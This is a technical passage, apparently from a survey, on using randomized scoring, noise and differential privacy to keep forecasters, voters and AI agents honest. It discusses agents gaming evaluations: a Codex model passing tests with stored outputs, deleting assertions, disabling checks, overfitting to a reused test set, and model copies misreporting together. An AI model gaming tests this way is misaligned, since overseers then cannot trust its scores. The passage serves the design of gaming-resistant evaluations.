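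The forecaster sees the noise before it acts. That would defeat an evaluator that relies on noisy actions for protection, but it does no harm here because the noise limits how precisely nature, not the forecaster, can choose its moves.

Under these conditions, Qiao and Zhao prove that the subsampled step calibration error is truthful up to a factor of order √ln(1/c), plus a term that grows only as a power of ln(T/c). The factor depends very weakly on the amount of noise. Ignoring constants, √ln(1/c) is 1.5 for c = 0.1, 2.1 for c = 0.01 and 3.7 for c = 0.000001.

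The proof has four main steps:

1. Divide the range of probabilities into cells of width c/T². Each round's probability falls in any given cell with a chance of at most 1/T², so moving the threshold within a cell hardly changes the total. Only about T²/c thresholds matter, instead of infinitely many.
2. At any fixed threshold, honest errors average out to zero, and their total is typically of order √T or less. The largest of K such totals is of order √(T ln K), which here gives √(T ln(T/c)).
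3. To remove the T inside the logarithm, start with a coarse grid of about 1/c thresholds, which contributes √(T ln(1/c)), and refine it in stages. Each stage halves the width of the cells. Because of the noise, it also halves the limit on how many rounds a cell is likely to contain, so the corrections shrink quickly.
4. Random selection of rounds gives every strategy a penalty of order √V or more, as before.

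The first and third steps depend on the noise, which stops nature from placing many probabilities right next to a threshold where the penalty jumps.

This measure needs both kinds of randomness. Qiao and Zhao construct a problem with c = 1/T in which, if the evaluator scores every round, the best strategy has a constant penalty and honest forecasts have a penalty of order √(T ln T). They also show that the factor √ln(1/c) is the best possible for the subsampled measure. Their noisy version of the halving game repeats each step over many rounds and completes about log₂(1/c) steps before the noise is wider than the next change. When c is as small as 2^(−T), the factor grows to order √T, and the original gap returns.

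If the events are independent and their probabilities are fixed in advance, the subsampled step calibration error is truthful up to a constant factor even without noise in the probabilities. So an evaluator who writes all the questions beforehand and can make sure that no answer affects another doesn't have to rely on noise in the world.

### Hedging survives the noise

U-Calibration error has a second flaw, which noise doesn't fix. Suppose the true probability is 20% in half the rounds and 80% in the other half. An honest forecaster's penalty is of order √T, but a forecaster who says 40% and 60% instead has an expected penalty that shrinks exponentially as T grows.

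For example, a user can pay 0.3 for protection against an event that would cost 1. With honest forecasts, the user goes without protection when the forecast is 20% and buys it when the forecast is 80%, for an average cost of (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. With the hedged forecasts, the user buys protection every time and pays 0.3, which is 20% more. The U-Calibration error for this user is still zero, because it compares the user's cost only with the cost of taking the same action in every round.

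Honest forecasts expose some users to bad luck. Someone whose protection costs just over 0.2 goes without it when the forecast is 20%. If slightly more than 20% of those events happen, always buying protection would have been cheaper, and the honest forecaster is penalized for this regret.

Qiao and Zhao then add noise by drawing each probability uniformly from an interval around 20% or 80%. A forecaster who says 40% and 60% still gets a penalty near zero, while an honest forecaster's penalty is still at least of order T^(1/3). The noise fails because hedging doesn't depend on precision. In the original example, any report strictly between 20% and 50% works for the unlikely events, with the mirror image for the likely ones, so the loophole is a plateau, like deleting an assertion to make a test pass.

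Step calibration closes this loophole by comparing the events with the forecasts themselves. Over 10,000 rounds, the hedger forecasts 40% for 5,000 events. These forecasts add up to 2,000, but only about 1,000 of the events happen, so the hedger's penalty is about 1,000. An honest forecaster's penalty is typically well below 100. The table shows how expected penalties grow with T, leaving out constants.

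| Measure | Problem | Best strategy | Honest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Calibration | Halving game, no noise | √T or less | T |
| U-Calibration | 20% and 80%, no noise | almost zero | √T |
| U-Calibration | 20% and 80%, with noise | almost zero | T^(1/3) or more |
| Subsampled step calibration | Halving game, no noise | √T or less | T |
| Subsampled step calibration | Halving game, with noise | √T or less | √(T ln(1/c)) |
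| Subsampled step calibration | 20% and 80%, with or without noise | √T | √T |

### What the guarantee leaves open

With a constant factor, a forecaster can still gain by being dishonest. If the factor is 2, an honest forecaster might get a penalty of 40 over 10,000 rounds while a dishonest one gets 20. The gain is only 0.002 per round, so the measure is approximately incentive compatible with a small γ. But if the evaluator ranks forecasters and rewards the winner, a factor of 2 may well decide who wins.

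The proved constants are also too large to be useful in practice. Qiao and Zhao's bound on the honest penalty starts with (547√ln(1/c) + 1,161) times the expected value of √V. No penalty can exceed T, but for c = 0.01 and probabilities near ½, the full bound drops below T only after about 1.8 million rounds. Real penalties are probably much smaller, but an evaluator would have to check this by simulation.

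The noise must also be outside the forecaster's control. Qiao and Zhao suggest thinking of it as extra information that shifts the forecaster's belief unpredictably. The theorem doesn't cover a forecaster who can influence those shifts by choosing which evidence to gather. It also doesn't cover questions whose answers the forecaster already knows, because a probability of exactly 0 or 1 has no bounded density. Haghtalab and colleagues add that their own guarantee fails if the forecasts influence the events.

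Injecting the noise is difficult. Suppose the evaluator flips each outcome with a randomly drawn probability q and tells the forecaster q beforehand. An event with probability p is then recorded as happening with probability p + q − 2pq, which is still ½ when p = ½. These flips would hardly disturb the halving game, because it involves probabilities near ½.

### Exactly truthful measures

Hartline and colleagues found a complete and sound measure under which honesty is exactly optimal, provided that the forecaster submits all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes and that the events are independent. The evaluator picks a random boundary between 0 and 1, splits the forecasts into those below it and those above, and squares the total error in each group. The penalty is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all possible boundaries. Its expected value is

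(the same penalty with true probabilities in place of outcomes) + V/T²

Honest reports make the first term zero, and no report can change the second. The variances of independent events add up, so sampling error contributes the same amount however the forecaster groups its reports. Honesty would be optimal even without the random boundary. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that squared errors of this kind are truthful for any grouping that doesn't depend on the outcomes.

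The reward for honesty can be small, though. When the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, honest forecasts have an expected penalty of about 0.241/T, which is less than 4% below the 0.25/T penalty for always reporting 50%.

Lu and colleagues also show that truthfulness matters even when nobody is deliberately gaming the measure. They compared versions of an image classifier saved during training. When they changed the number of groups from 5 to 2,000, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed under a standard calibration error but kept the same direction under their truthful measures.

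*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive between forecasts, even if the events are independent. Suppose n fair coin flips are followed by n events that are certain to happen. With probability 2^(−n), every coin lands tails, and an honest forecaster has given n forecasts of 50% for heads that never came up. The forecaster can then keep saying 50% for the certain events and end up perfectly calibrated.

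Such histories are so rare that the incentive to cheat can be made negligible. Gokul and colleagues take smooth calibration error per round, subtract an allowance for sampling error, replace negative results with zero, and add a small multiple of the squared error. An honest forecaster's calibration error almost never exceeds the allowance, so cheating gains almost nothing. For large enough T, honesty is optimal up to a factor of 1 + exp(−T^(1−2a)/64), where the allowance is T^(−a) and a can be any number between 0 and ½. With a = ¼ and a million rounds, the formula gives an allowance of about 0.03 per round and a factor that exceeds 1 by less than one millionth.

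This construction needs no noise in the probabilities. It is complete, so by Qiao and Zhao's impossibility result it can't be decision-theoretic. An evaluator can now get honest forecasts and a meaningful calibration score without noise in the world. But an evaluator who also wants a low penalty to protect every user still needs that noise when later probabilities can respond to earlier outcomes.

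## Adding measured noise so that no single report or query matters much

A forecaster's penalty depends only on its own forecasts and the events. But evaluators often base one decision on reports from many agents, and an agent that cares about the decision may lie to influence it. Suppose 1,000 agents vote on which of three designs a company should build. Design A has 400 votes, B has 399 and C has 201. One of C's supporters values C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. If this agent votes honestly, A wins. If it switches to B, A and B tie, and a coin toss between them gives the agent an expected utility of 0.45 instead of 0.

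The lie works because a single vote can change the result completely. An evaluator can prevent that by choosing the winner at random, with probabilities that change only slightly when one report changes.

### Limiting what one report can change

*Differential privacy* is a way to publish facts about a group while revealing very little about any member. As McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), it also gives participants little reason to lie. A randomized rule is ε-differentially private if, for every outcome *s* and any change to one report,

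P(*s* | original reports) ≤ e^ε × P(*s* | reports with one changed)

Let u(*s*) be an agent's utility from outcome *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying the definition to each outcome and adding up gives

E[u | lie] ≤ e^ε × E[u | honest]

The gain from lying is therefore at most (e^ε − 1) × E[u | honest], which is never more than e^ε − 1. With ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.105, so the evaluation is approximately incentive compatible with γ ≈ 0.105. The limit holds whatever the other agents report, even if the agent knows their reports, as long as it can't see the random draw.

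### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism* achieves this for almost any decision. Let F(*s*) be the quality of option *s* according to the reports, from 0 to 1. It could be an average rating or a share of the votes. If one of the n reports can change F by at most 1/n, the evaluator picks *s* with probability

exp(nεF(*s*)/2) / (the sum of exp(nεF(*s*′)/2) over all options *s*′)

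Changing one report changes the numerator and the denominator by at most a factor of e^(ε/2) each, so the probability changes by at most a factor of e^ε.

In the vote above, nF is the number of votes for a design, so with ε = 0.1 each extra vote multiplies the design's weight by about 1.05. If C's supporter votes honestly, A wins with probability 51.2% and B with probability 48.7%. If the supporter switches to B, A and B each have a 50% chance. The supporter now gains about 0.011 by lying, instead of 0.45.

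In return, the evaluator sometimes picks a worse option. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, give a bound on the expected loss in quality, which for m options is

(4/(nε)) × ln(nεm/2)

The table compares this bound with the exact worst case for ten options and ε = 0.1. In the worst case, nine options tie for second place, about 42/n behind the best.

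| Reports | Bound on the loss | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 1, so uninformative | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.0022 |

The evaluator needs about 220 reports to keep the loss below 0.1, and about 2,200 to keep it below 0.01. Halving ε roughly halves the possible gain from lying but doubles the worst-case loss.

### Indifference is not honesty

Nissim and colleagues raise three objections to using differential privacy in this way. First, McSherry and Talwar give no method for choosing ε. Second, every strategy is nearly as good as every other, so honesty has no special advantage. Third, lying can still be strictly better, as it is for C's supporter. If all 201 of C's supporters switch, B wins almost every time, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that nobody wanted C.

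*Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) suggests that people may not lie for a tiny gain, because the discomfort of lying or the effort of working out a good lie may outweigh it. This is less reassuring for AI agents, because training can find very small advantages. By the earlier formula, if the same near-tie came up every time, an agent would need about 12,000 attempts at each vote to notice a gain of 0.011, and a long training run could provide that many.

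Nissim and colleagues instead add a small chance of punishment for misreporting. In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes. An applicant might rank their second choice last to improve the chances of their first. Most of the time, the government chooses a pair with the exponential mechanism, and each applicant joins the funded programme they prefer. With probability q, it picks a pair at random and assigns each applicant to whichever of the two they ranked higher.

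Suppose an applicant values the programmes at 1, 2/3 and 1/3. If it has swapped its second and third choices, the random draw produces that pair one time in three, and the applicant loses 1/3. It therefore loses q/9 on average by lying. Nissim and colleagues use 2ε as an upper limit on what the lie can gain from the exponential mechanism, so reporting truthfully is the applicant's best choice if q is at least 18ε.

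With ε = 0.1, q would have to be 1.8, which is impossible because q cannot exceed 1. With ε = 0.002, q is 3.6%, and the exponential mechanism loses at most about 0.05 in average value for 10,000 applicants. Both q and this loss shrink as the number of applicants grows. In general, Nissim and colleagues get within order √(ln n / n) of the best outcome.

The punishment works only if the evaluator can hold agents to their reports in a way that matters to them. If an agent recommends tools for its own later work, the evaluator could make it use the tool it ranked first. But an agent that judges other agents' work may have no such stake in what it reports.

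### Many copies of one model

If an agent controls k reports, changing each one multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing all k multiplies it by at most e^(kε), so the agent gains at most e^(kε) − 1 by lying. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.65 for five reports, but for seven it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

Copies of the same model may all submit the same false report without communicating, because they have the same training. The evaluator should therefore count them as one agent with many reports. To keep the gain below 0.105 for a model with 100 copies, ε must be 0.001, and the evaluator needs 100 times as many reports for the same accuracy. If every report comes from one model, noise can't make the outcome both accurate and hard for that model to influence.

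### Reusing a test set

A similar problem arises when an evaluator scores many submissions on the same hidden test, with test questions in place of reports. Each score reveals a little about the answers, and a developer who keeps submitting can combine these hints.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and an agent that knows none of the answers submits 1,000 random answer sheets. Each sheet typically scores within a couple of percentage points of 50%. The agent reverses every sheet that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets. After the reversals, the sheets average about 51.3%, and the majority vote scores about 79%, though the agent would still score about 50% on new questions.

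Suppose the evaluator adds random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to every score it announces. The agent then often reverses the wrong sheets, so its majority vote is right only about 60% of the time. It would need about 11,000 sheets to get back to 79%. As with randomly flipped verdicts, this delay helps mainly if the evaluator limits submissions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues developed this idea in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their evaluator compares each result on the training data with the result on the hidden test. If the two are close, it reports only the training result, which reveals very little about the test. Otherwise it reports the test result with noise added. It also adds noise to the comparison. Differential privacy ensures that the reported results stay close to what fresh data would give.

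For a test with n questions and a fixed accuracy, noise raises the number of queries the evaluator can safely answer from roughly n to roughly n², even if each query depends on earlier answers. In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2015) proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can answer many more than n² such queries in general.

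A leaderboard can do better because it only has to track the best score so far. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that works without adding noise. It announces a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the scores it announces. With n questions and k submissions, its error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), and no rule can get the error below order √(ln k / n). For 1,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, these are about 0.24 and 0.08, ignoring constants.

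Reusing test data has often done less damage than it could in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Developers can also test several versions of a language model privately on a leaderboard and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good, the best score is about two standard errors too high on average. Adding noise to the scores would increase this error.

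All these methods are meant to keep the announced score close to the score on fresh questions of the same kind. They don't help against an exploit that also works on fresh questions, such as disabling a check.

Noise in the data can reduce the accuracy lost to privacy. Suppose an evaluator wants accurate error rates for every classifier in a class of VC dimension d. Haghtalab and colleagues showed in 2020 that a private method can keep the error in these estimates to about ln^(3/8)(1/σ) × √(d/n) on σ-smooth data, ignoring slowly growing factors. This bound doesn't depend on how many classifiers the class contains.

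### Exact honesty with payments

An evaluator that can charge the agents can add noise and still make honesty exactly optimal. *Black-Box Randomized Reductions in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dughmi and Roughgarden, 2014) considers problems such as choosing which public projects to build within a budget. Each participant reports how much it values each project, and the evaluator wants the highest total value. Finding the exact optimum can take too long, but a small random perturbation can make the problem easy, as with the simplex method.

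Perturbing the reported values and then optimizing generally gives participants a reason to lie. Dughmi and Roughgarden perturb the solutions instead. Before looking at the reports, the evaluator replaces each possible choice with a lottery that usually carries it out. It then picks the lottery with the highest expected total value. If v is the list of values, x a choice and P the random perturbation matrix, the two methods are linked by

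(Pv) · x = v · (Pᵀx)

The left side is the perturbed problem, which is fast to solve. The right side uses the reported values unchanged, which makes it possible to set payments that encourage honest reporting. Each participant pays the amount by which its presence reduces the expected value to everyone else.

For example, suppose option A goes ahead with probability 96% if the evaluator picks it, and option B always goes ahead if picked. One participant values A at 10 and B at nothing. Another values B at 9.8 and A at nothing. Picking A is worth 9.6 on average, so the evaluator picks B. If the first participant exaggerates to get A picked, it must pay 9.8 for a lottery that is worth 9.6 to it, so honesty remains optimal. The perturbation reduces the total value by 2%, from the best possible 10 to 9.8.

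Dughmi and Roughgarden prove that this works for a broad class of problems, and that the evaluator can get the expected total value as close to the best possible as it likes. They also point out that no payment scheme can make some nearly optimal algorithms nearly truthful. Their guarantee assumes that agents care only about their average payoff. A developer could subtract the payments from an agent's reward during training, but the agents' values would have to be on a common scale.

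### What chance can't do for voting

Without payments, exact honesty is much harder to achieve. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether randomness offers a way out. He gave three examples of rules under which no voter can ever gain by lying:

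- Draw one ballot at random and choose its favourite.
- Draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two rules to use.

Gibbard calls these examples unattractive, but he proved that any rule based on rankings that gives voters no reason to lie must be a random mixture of similar rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or allows only two possible winners. Drawing one ballot at random gives an option with 60% support only a 60% chance of winning. Drawing two options out of ten at random leaves out the best option 80% of the time, even if all the voters agree on it. If the rule must also never choose an option that every voter ranks below some other option, only random mixtures of dictatorships remain, in which one voter is drawn at random and that voter's top choice wins.

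Allowing a small gain from lying changes this. Birrell and Pass take any ordinary voting rule and count how many votes would have to change for each option to win. An option's probability of being picked falls linearly as this number rises and reaches zero at a cutoff, so their rule, unlike the exponential mechanism, never picks an option that is far behind. With 100 million voters, three options and an allowed gain of 0.001, the option picked is always one that could have won with at most 12,500 changed votes. With 1,000 voters and an allowed gain of 0.1, the limit is 122 votes.

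With n voters, the allowed gain has to be well above 1/n. Birrell and Pass prove that when it is well below 1/n, Gibbard's theorem applies again and the only voting rules left are his random mixtures.

### How often can a lie pay?

Several results limit how rare a voting rule can make opportunities to gain by lying. This matters because a rule that rewards lies only extremely rarely might still be acceptable. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended this to any number of options. When all rankings are equally likely, the chance that some voter can gain by lying shrinks no faster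 than polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow.

The proved minimum is far too small to use as an estimate, since it includes a factor of n^(−67). *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) found that, for many common voting rules, the chance that a group of B voters among n can gain by lying is of order B/√n, until it reaches a constant. Ignoring constants, that is 1% for one voter among 10,000 and 10% for a group of ten. If someone can tamper with a fixed share of the votes, however small, the chance no longer falls as the number of voters grows.

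Making the last-placed option win is much harder. For many rules that award points by rank, Xia shows that the chance that a group of B among n can do this is of order (B/√n)^(m−1) with m options. For four options and a group of ten among 10,000, that is 0.1% instead of 10%. The chance is smaller because all the options must be nearly tied, not just two, which resembles the difference between a box and a slab in the analysis of noisy actions.

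### Which voting problems noise removes

Two groups independently proposed using smoothed analysis to study elections. *Towards Reality* (Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rothe, 2020) suggested adding noise to the votes to test whether manipulation is hard to compute in practice. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) used the approach to study voting paradoxes, such as a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. As the number of voters grows, the worst-case probability of such a cycle after noise either falls exponentially or doesn't approach zero.

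*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) explains when independent noise in each voter's ranking makes it unlikely that a small group can change the winner. A small group can do this only when the result is very close, and these near-ties form thin slabs in the space of possible votes. The noisy votes are unlikely to fall in one of these slabs as long as the group is much smaller than √n, where n is the number of voters.

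For example, suppose 10,000 voters each support one of the two leading options and have a 10% chance of accidentally voting for the other. These errors give the lead a standard deviation of 60 votes. Ten supporters of a third option can overturn a lead of at most ten by switching to the runner-up. By the earlier slab formula, the chance of a lead that small is at most about 0.4 × 10/60, or 7%. With a million voters, the bound falls to about 0.7%.

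Other failures occur across a wide range of inputs, and noise doesn't remove them. Under the Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. If 60 voters rank the options A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, then B wins by 140 points to 120, although a majority put A first. Changing a few votes would not change the winner or the majority's first choice.

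Even where noise helps, it may require an enormous number of voters. The general bounds depend on the least likely change to a ranking, usually a complete reversal. In a standard noise model, each swapped pair of options multiplies the probability of a ranking by a factor φ. With five options and φ = 0.5, the probability of a complete reversal is about 0.0001. The bound then guarantees nothing until there are more than 900 billion voters, even if we ignore a large constant.

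Flanigan and colleagues derive better bounds for this model that depend on the voting rule. The number of voters required grows moderately with the number of options under the Borda count, but exponentially under veto, where the option with the fewest last places wins. If everyone ranks the same two options at the top, neither gets any last places, and small errors rarely break the tie.

These results describe how likely it is, before the votes are known, that an agent could gain by lying. An agent that sees a near-tie knows that lying may help it, whereas differential privacy limits the gain even then. The results also assume that each agent's noise is independent, which may not be true of copies of one model.

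### Making an honest rule less wasteful

Noise can also reduce the value lost under a rule that is already truthful, meaning that no agent can gain by lying. One such rule is *random priority*, in which agents take turns in a random order and each picks its favourite remaining item. Lying doesn't help because an agent's report affects only what it gets on its turn. But in the worst case, the total value is below the best possible by a factor of order √n for n agents, and no truthful rule has a better worst case.

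*Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms* (Deng, Gao and Zhang, 2017) shows that perturbing the agents' values with a little noise lowers this factor to a constant that doesn't depend on n. The constant grows as a power of 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise, so it can be large when the noise is small. If the values are independent and uniformly random, the average factor is at most 1 + e, or about 3.7.

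In the known worst cases, all the agents rank the items in the same order and value each one at nearly 1 or nearly 0. Independent noise breaks up that shared order. An evaluator that uses random priority to assign tasks to copies of one model might not get this benefit, because the copies may still rank the tasks the same way.

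## Drawing the scoring rule at random

The lotteries in the last section choose between options based on agents' reports. More often, an agent submits work and the evaluator scores it with a rule. An evaluator with several suitable rules can announce them all, state the probability of each, and draw one after the agent has finished, so the agent works without knowing which rule will apply. How well this discourages exploits depends mainly on how much the agent must give up to use one.

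### How steeply acceptance may rise

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study an evaluator that accepts or rejects agents on the basis of one number, such as a test result. An agent can pay to fake a better number, which doesn't change its true quality. Let f(x) be the probability that the evaluator accepts an agent showing x. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of faking a move from x to x′, as a fraction of what acceptance is worth to the agent. Faking raises the chance of acceptance by f(x′) − f(x), so the agent gains nothing by it if

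f(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′)

If this condition holds for every pair of numbers, nobody has a reason to fake. Under a fixed rule, the probability of acceptance jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, so the rule breaks the condition whenever someone loses less by faking their way across the cutoff than they gain from acceptance. Drawing the cutoff at random makes the probability rise gradually instead.

In Braverman and Garg's simplest example, half the agents are good and show a 2, the highest possible number. The other half are bad and show a 1, but they can fake a 2, which lowers their utility by 0.5. Every fixed rule is right only half the time. For example, a rule that accepts only 2s ends up accepting everyone, because all the bad agents fake a 2.

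Now suppose the evaluator accepts every 2 and a random half of the 1s. Faking would raise a bad agent's chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 1, a gain that exactly offsets the effort of faking. Braverman and Garg assume that agents fake only for a strict gain, so the bad agents stay at 1. The evaluator is right about all the good agents and half the bad ones, for an accuracy of 0.75.

The example extends easily to any cost c between 0 and 1. If nobody fakes, the accuracy is

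½ f(2) + ½ (1 − f(1)) = ½ + ½ (f(2) − f(1))

The no-faking condition limits the last bracket to c, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + c)/2. If the bracket exceeds c, the bad agents fake and accuracy falls to ½. The evaluator can choose which errors to make. It can accept all the 2s and a share 1 − c of the 1s, or a share c of the 2s and none of the 1s.

### When a stricter fixed rule is enough

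Fixed rules fail in this example because the scale stops at 2. On a scale that goes higher, the evaluator can raise the cutoff. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, the scale runs from 1 to 100, agents are good from 50 upwards, and faking each point uses up a third of the value of acceptance. A fixed cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because an agent at 49 would use up the full value of acceptance to reach it. But the good agents at 50 and 51 have to fake to be accepted, which uses up 2/3 and 1/3 of that value respectively.

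Drawing the cutoff from 49, 50 and 51 with equal probability makes the chance of acceptance rise by a third per point, so nobody fakes. But the evaluator wrongly accepts a third of the agents at 49 and wrongly rejects a third of those at 50. If all 100 values are equally common, the error rate is 0.67%. With the fixed cutoff, the evaluator makes no errors, but the good agents waste effort equal to 0.01 per agent in the whole population. An evaluator that cares only about accuracy should use the fixed cutoff, while one that also counts the good agents' wasted effort should slightly prefer the random one.

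Braverman and Garg call accuracy minus this wasted effort *efficiency*. They prove that some rule under which nobody fakes is always among the most efficient, provided that showing a worse number is free and faking in two steps is never cheaper than faking directly. The proof starts from any rule f and replaces it with

g(x) = the maximum over y of f(y) − c(x, y)

The new rule immediately gives each agent the chance it could have reached by faking, minus the effort faking would have taken. Agents then gain nothing by faking, and the good ones don't waste effort on it.

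Test suites usually resemble the first example, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Codex's stored outputs already came close to that limit, which left little room to raise the pass mark.

### What cheap exploits do to the guarantee

In the two-type example, accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.55 when faking reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, and to 0.505 when it reduces the payoff by 0.01. An evaluator that ignored the work and tossed a coin would get 0.5. As agents become more capable, they can probably find and build exploits more easily, so this protection weakens.

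For some agents, c may already be zero or less. Codex's table was much shorter than its real compiler, so the exploit may have been less work than an honest attempt. For an agent in training, c includes only what the training reward penalizes, such as long outputs. If the reward ignores the effort of building an exploit, c is zero however hard the exploit was to build.

Since c is a ratio, the evaluator can raise it in two ways. It can make the exploit harder, for example by keeping the expected outputs where the agent can't read them, or it can make acceptance less valuable. In the two-type example, where c is 0.1, cutting the value of acceptance to a tenth raises c to 1, and a fixed rule then sorts everyone correctly.

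An evaluator that sets training rewards may not need a lottery. It can give every 1 a reward of 0.5 instead of accepting half the 1s at random, and by the averaging identity, an agent that maximizes its expected score will behave the same way. Random acceptance is useful for decisions that the evaluator can't split, such as whether to release a model.

### Keeping the promise to randomize

Once the lottery has stopped agents from faking, the evaluator has a reason to abandon it. In the two-type example, every agent that shows a 1 is then bad, so rejecting all of them would raise the accuracy from 0.75 to 1. If agents expect this, they fake, and accuracy falls to 0.5. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the evaluator could do better still by abandoning the random rule after the agents have acted. The lottery therefore requires *commitment*,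 a binding promise to randomize as announced.

Commitment is harder with several evaluators, because each has little influence on how agents behave and so little reason to keep its promise. The right probabilities also depend on the number of evaluators. Suppose an agent needs only one acceptance from two independent evaluators, and a single fake fools both but reduces the agent's utility by 0.5. If each evaluator accepts a share p of the 1s, faking raises the agent's chance of at least one acceptance by (1 − p)². To deter faking, each then needs to accept only 29% of the 1s, instead of the 50% a single evaluator would need, provided the other does the same.

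Noise in the evidence can replace the promise. Suppose the evaluator sees only a noisy reading of each agent's number, in which a 2 always reads as 2 but a 1 reads as 2 half the time, and accepts every agent whose reading is 2. A bad agent that doesn't fake is then accepted half the time. As before, faking leaves it no better or worse off, and the accuracy is 0.75.

This time the evaluator has no reason to change its rule, because two-thirds of the agents with a reading of 2 are good and all those with a reading of 1 are bad. Braverman and Garg point out that restricting what an institution sees is easier than making it ignore what it knows. A developer could give the people who decide on a release only a noisy summary of the test results, but this fails if they can also look up the full results.

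An evaluator that uses a non-random rule can face the same temptation. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) considers an evaluator that estimates some quality from data that agents can inflate, and that must choose how much weight to give the data. In the paper's example, the correct weight is 1 if nobody manipulates. If the evaluator keeps re-estimating the weight as agents respond, it settles at 0.7. Estimates are most accurate at a lower weight, perhaps 0.6, because agents manipulate less when the data count for less. But the best weight for the cleaner data gathered at 0.6 is about 0.75, so an evaluator that has not committed to 0.6 will raise the weight, and agents will manipulate more again.

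### Mixing two rules that fail differently

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the idea from one number to any set of features and any kind of classifier. The evaluator announces a probability for each classifier and draws a new classifier for every decision. The best choice of probabilities can never be less accurate than the best single classifier, because the evaluator could put all the probability on that classifier.

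For two classifiers with equal probability, they identify three ways in which the draw reduces gaming. Here acceptance is again worth 1 to the agent:

- *Dilution.* Gaming one classifier costs less than 0.5, but gaming the second as well would cost more than another 0.5. The agent games only one and gets in half the time instead of every time.
- *Deterrence.* Gaming either classifier costs between 0.5 and 1, and gaming both costs at least 1. The agent would pay that much for certain acceptance but not for half a chance, so it games neither.
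- *Settling.* One classifier already accepts the agent. Satisfying the other would cost between 0.5 and 1 but add only half a chance, so the agent leaves its features alone.

All three can also affect good agents that one of the classifiers wrongly rejects. Mixing helps when most of the agents it discourages are bad. The best pairs are therefore classifiers that are accurate on unaltered features but that agents have to game in different ways.

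Suppose a coding agent will be graded on one of two test suites, drawn at random, and needs a separate table of stored answers to game each. If the effort of building each table equals 0.6 of the reward for passing, the agent builds neither, although it would have built one for a single known suite. If the effort is 0.3, it builds both, and the draw makes no difference. With four suites, the agent would build none at that level of effort, because each table would add only 0.25 to its expected reward. Adding suites doesn't help against an exploit that works on all of them, such as disabling a check that every suite relies on.

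Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on data about house prices, consumer credit and credit card fraud. They simulated agents that changed their features whenever doing so benefited them, and measured accuracy after the changes, giving good and bad agents equal weight. The best mixture they found was more accurate than the best single tree by up to 0.15 on the house data, 0.08 on the credit data and 0.13 on the fraud data.

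These are the largest gaps across a range of difficulty levels for gaming, measured on a single split of each dataset. The two methods were about equally accurate when gaming was very hard, because nobody gamed, and both fell to chance when it was very easy, because everyone did. At one difficulty level on the credit data, the mixture did worse than the single tree, partly because the researchers selected both on separate training data.

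Using more than two trees helped little. Extra trees raised accuracy modestly on the fraud data and sometimes lowered it on the other two datasets. The four-suite example suggests that extra rules should help when each requires a different exploit. But trees trained on the same data probably share many weaknesses, so an agent that games two of them may often game a third without extra effort.

### Secrecy compared with an announced lottery

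An evaluator could instead keep one fixed rule secret, but agents would stay uncertain only until they had seen enough of its decisions. Geary and Gouk simulated agents that reported their results to one another, with 5% of the reports wrong. At first, a secret tree did at least as well as the announced mixture on the fraud data, and much better on the other two datasets. After about 100 pooled reports on the fraud data, the agents had largely worked out which tree was in use, and its accuracy fell below that of the mixture.

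On all three datasets, the mixture's accuracy ended within 0.05 of its value under full disclosure because agents had little left to discover. They could learn which trees were in the mixture, but not which one the evaluator would draw next.

This difference matters for AI agents, which can pool observations unintentionally. A long training run against one hidden test suite gives the model far more evidence than Geary and Gouk's agents needed. Secrecy is more useful for an evaluation that runs once and returns no individual results.

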